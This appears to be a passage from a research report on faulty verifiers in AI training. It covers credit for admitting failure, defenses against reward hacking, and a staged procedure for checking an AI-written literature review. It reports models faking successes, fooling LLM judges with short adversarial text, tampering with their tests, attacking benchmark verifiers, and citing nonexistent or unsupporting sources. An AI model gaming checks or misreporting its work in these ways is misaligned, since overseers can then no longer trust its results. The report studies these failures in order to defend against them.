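The right amount of credit for admitting failure depends on the audit. In the earlier example of an audit with penalties, a success earned 1 point and a fake earned 0.1 on average. When a model detects that it has failed, admitting the failure therefore scores better than faking a success if the admission earns more than 0.1.

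But too much credit for admitting failure rewards giving up. Suppose honest attempts succeed half the time, and the model cannot recognize its own failures, so it submits them as finished work. An attempt then earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 on average. If admitting failure earned more than that, the model would score higher by declaring failure without trying.

This argument is about incentives, and a real model might respond to them differently. It could learn to attach vague warnings to everything, which would make its reports safer for the model but no more useful to the reader. Developers should therefore give credit only for admissions specific enough to check, such as those that state which step failed and what remains to be done. They can also include some tasks they know are impossible, where admitting failure is the right answer and easy to grade.

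### Remedies tested during training

Few of these ideas have been tested on a model that was learning to get around them. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defense against exploitable false accepts during training, each on a single task or a few models.

One of these studies hardened an LLM judge by searching for short pieces of text that made it accept wrong answers, then training it to reject answers containing them. Across ten training runs, the average number of false accepts fell from 655 to 42. The hardened judges also prevented all eight collapses that false accepts had caused with the original judges. But when the researchers repeated the search, they found new pieces of text that the hardened judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time, so a longer training run might still expose weaknesses.

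Some checks use the structure of the task to close a loophole. In one set of logic problems, a model is supposed to infer a general rule from examples, but the original checker tested only whether the model's answer gave the right label for each example. Models learned to list the labels without finding a rule. A stricter checker also tests the answer on a disguised version of the problem with the same logical structure. Only a real rule still works there, and models trained with this checker showed almost no gap between their rewards and their true performance. The method is effective and requires few resources, but someone has to design a new check for each kind of task.

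Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasionally using a trusted verifier could fix training with a faulty one. When the faulty verifier alone would have made accuracy stall, using the trusted one on every tenth step was mostly enough to restore progress. When it would have caused a collapse, every tenth step only delayed the collapse, and preventing it required using the trusted verifier on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the feature that fooled the faulty verifier and learned to combine it with correct work. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so only the trusted one gave useful feedback.

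A developer who needs a trusted check on half of all steps saves at most half the cost of checking every step. The developer may be able to spend that money more selectively. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model trained on its own most common answers, and the researchers obtained correct answers for 20% of the problems. This prevented a collapse when they chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. Estimating an error rate still requires a random sample, so a developer may need both kinds of sample.

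Repairing the worst tests is also efficient. Gupta and Joshi report that fixing the 18 worst test suites in Zhang's audit removes about half of the false accepts the audit predicted. The repairs may mainly make measurement more accurate, because Zhang found that replacing all the weak tests barely improved the models' ability. For agent tasks, Rajan cites a project in which one agent attacked Terminal-Bench's verifiers and another repaired them. This cut Claude Opus 5's success rate at fooling the verifiers from 69.9% to 12.1%, though nobody has shown how well the repaired verifiers would resist being fooled during training.

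Another approach uses the model's internal activity. Researchers found a pattern of activity associated with taking shortcuts in Phi-4-mini, which had ended up tampering with its tests in nearly every attempt. When they reduced the training credit for attempts that showed the pattern strongly, the model solved ten times as many problems (12.0%) but still tampered in a quarter of its attempts.

### Checking a literature review from start to finish

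Suppose an organization has 12 hours of a specialist's time to check an AI-written literature review with 200 claims, each citing one source. The organization told the model to provide a link and an exact supporting passage for each claim, and to list separately any claims it found no source for.

Assume that 14 of the 200 claims (7%) cite a source that does not exist or is incorrect, and that 46 (23%) cite a real source that does not support them. These rates are close to those Fan and colleagues measured for Claude Opus 4.5 with search on hard questions, and a current model would probably do better. The detection rates below are invented, and the example treats the specialist's reading as correct.

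1. A program looks up every reference. At the speed Naser measured, this takes about four minutes. All 75 of the confirmed matches that Naser double-checked were real, so the specialist can leave those alone. Assume the program fails to find the 14 bad references and also 14 real ones that are missing from its databases. The specialist spends three minutes on each of the 28 and deletes the 14 claims with bad references.
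2. The program searches each source for the supporting passage. Assume it finds no match for 16 of the unsupported claims, and none for 10 sound claims because of paywalls or badly converted files. The specialist reads these 26 sources at five minutes each and deletes the 16 claims.
3. A language model that played no part in writing or selecting the review compares each remaining claim with the passage and the text around it. Assume it flags 20 of the 30 unsupported claims and 14 sound ones. The specialist reads all 34 and deletes the 20.
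4. Of the 150 claims left, the specialist has read the sources for 24. A program picks 60 of the other 126 at random and mixes in six planted errors, taken from mistakes that survived checks of earlier reviews. The specialist reads all 66 and should find about five real errors.

| After this step | Specialist's time | Claims left | Wrong claims left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 0 | 200 | 60 (30%) |
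| Look up references | 1.4 hours | 186 | 46 (25%) |
| Search for passages | 2.2 hours | 170 | 30 (18%) |
| Compare claims with passages | 2.8 hours | 150 | 10 (7%) |
| Read a random sample | 5.5 hours | 145 | 5 (3%) |

The total is just under 12 hours, compared with nearly 17 hours for reading all 200. If the specialist had spent the same 12 hours reading sources at random, without the programs or the language model, 56 claims would have remained unread, about 17 of them wrong.

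The order matters because each step removes claims before a more expensive one begins. The random sample has to come last because it estimates the errors among claims that passed every other check. Five errors in 60 claims imply an error rate between roughly 3% and 18%, so the 66 claims nobody has read probably contain between two and twelve errors. An organization that needs greater certainty would have to pay for another five and a half hours of reading to cover them all.

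The sample also protects against bad assumptions about the earlier steps. Suppose the language model in the third step makes nearly the same mistakes as the one that wrote the review, and catches only five of the 30 unsupported claims. With fewer flagged claims to read, the specialist has time for a sample of 75. That sample should contain about 13 errors, a clear sign that something went wrong. Without the sample, the organization would have published 25 unsupported claims.

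The six planted errors are weaker evidence. If the specialist finds all six, the specialist's true detection rate could still be as low as 61%. But if the specialist misses two or three, the estimate from the sample is unreliable.

Training future models with the same procedure could teach them to pick passages that share many words with a claim without supporting it. The second and third steps would then catch fewer errors. The organization should therefore keep the specialist's reading out of training and watch whether the error rate in the random samples rises.

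None of these steps would reveal that the review left out a study. A review can support every sentence and still mislead by omitting research that contradicts it. Before opening the review, the specialist could list ten papers that any good account of the subject should discuss, including some with conflicting results, and then count how many the review covers.
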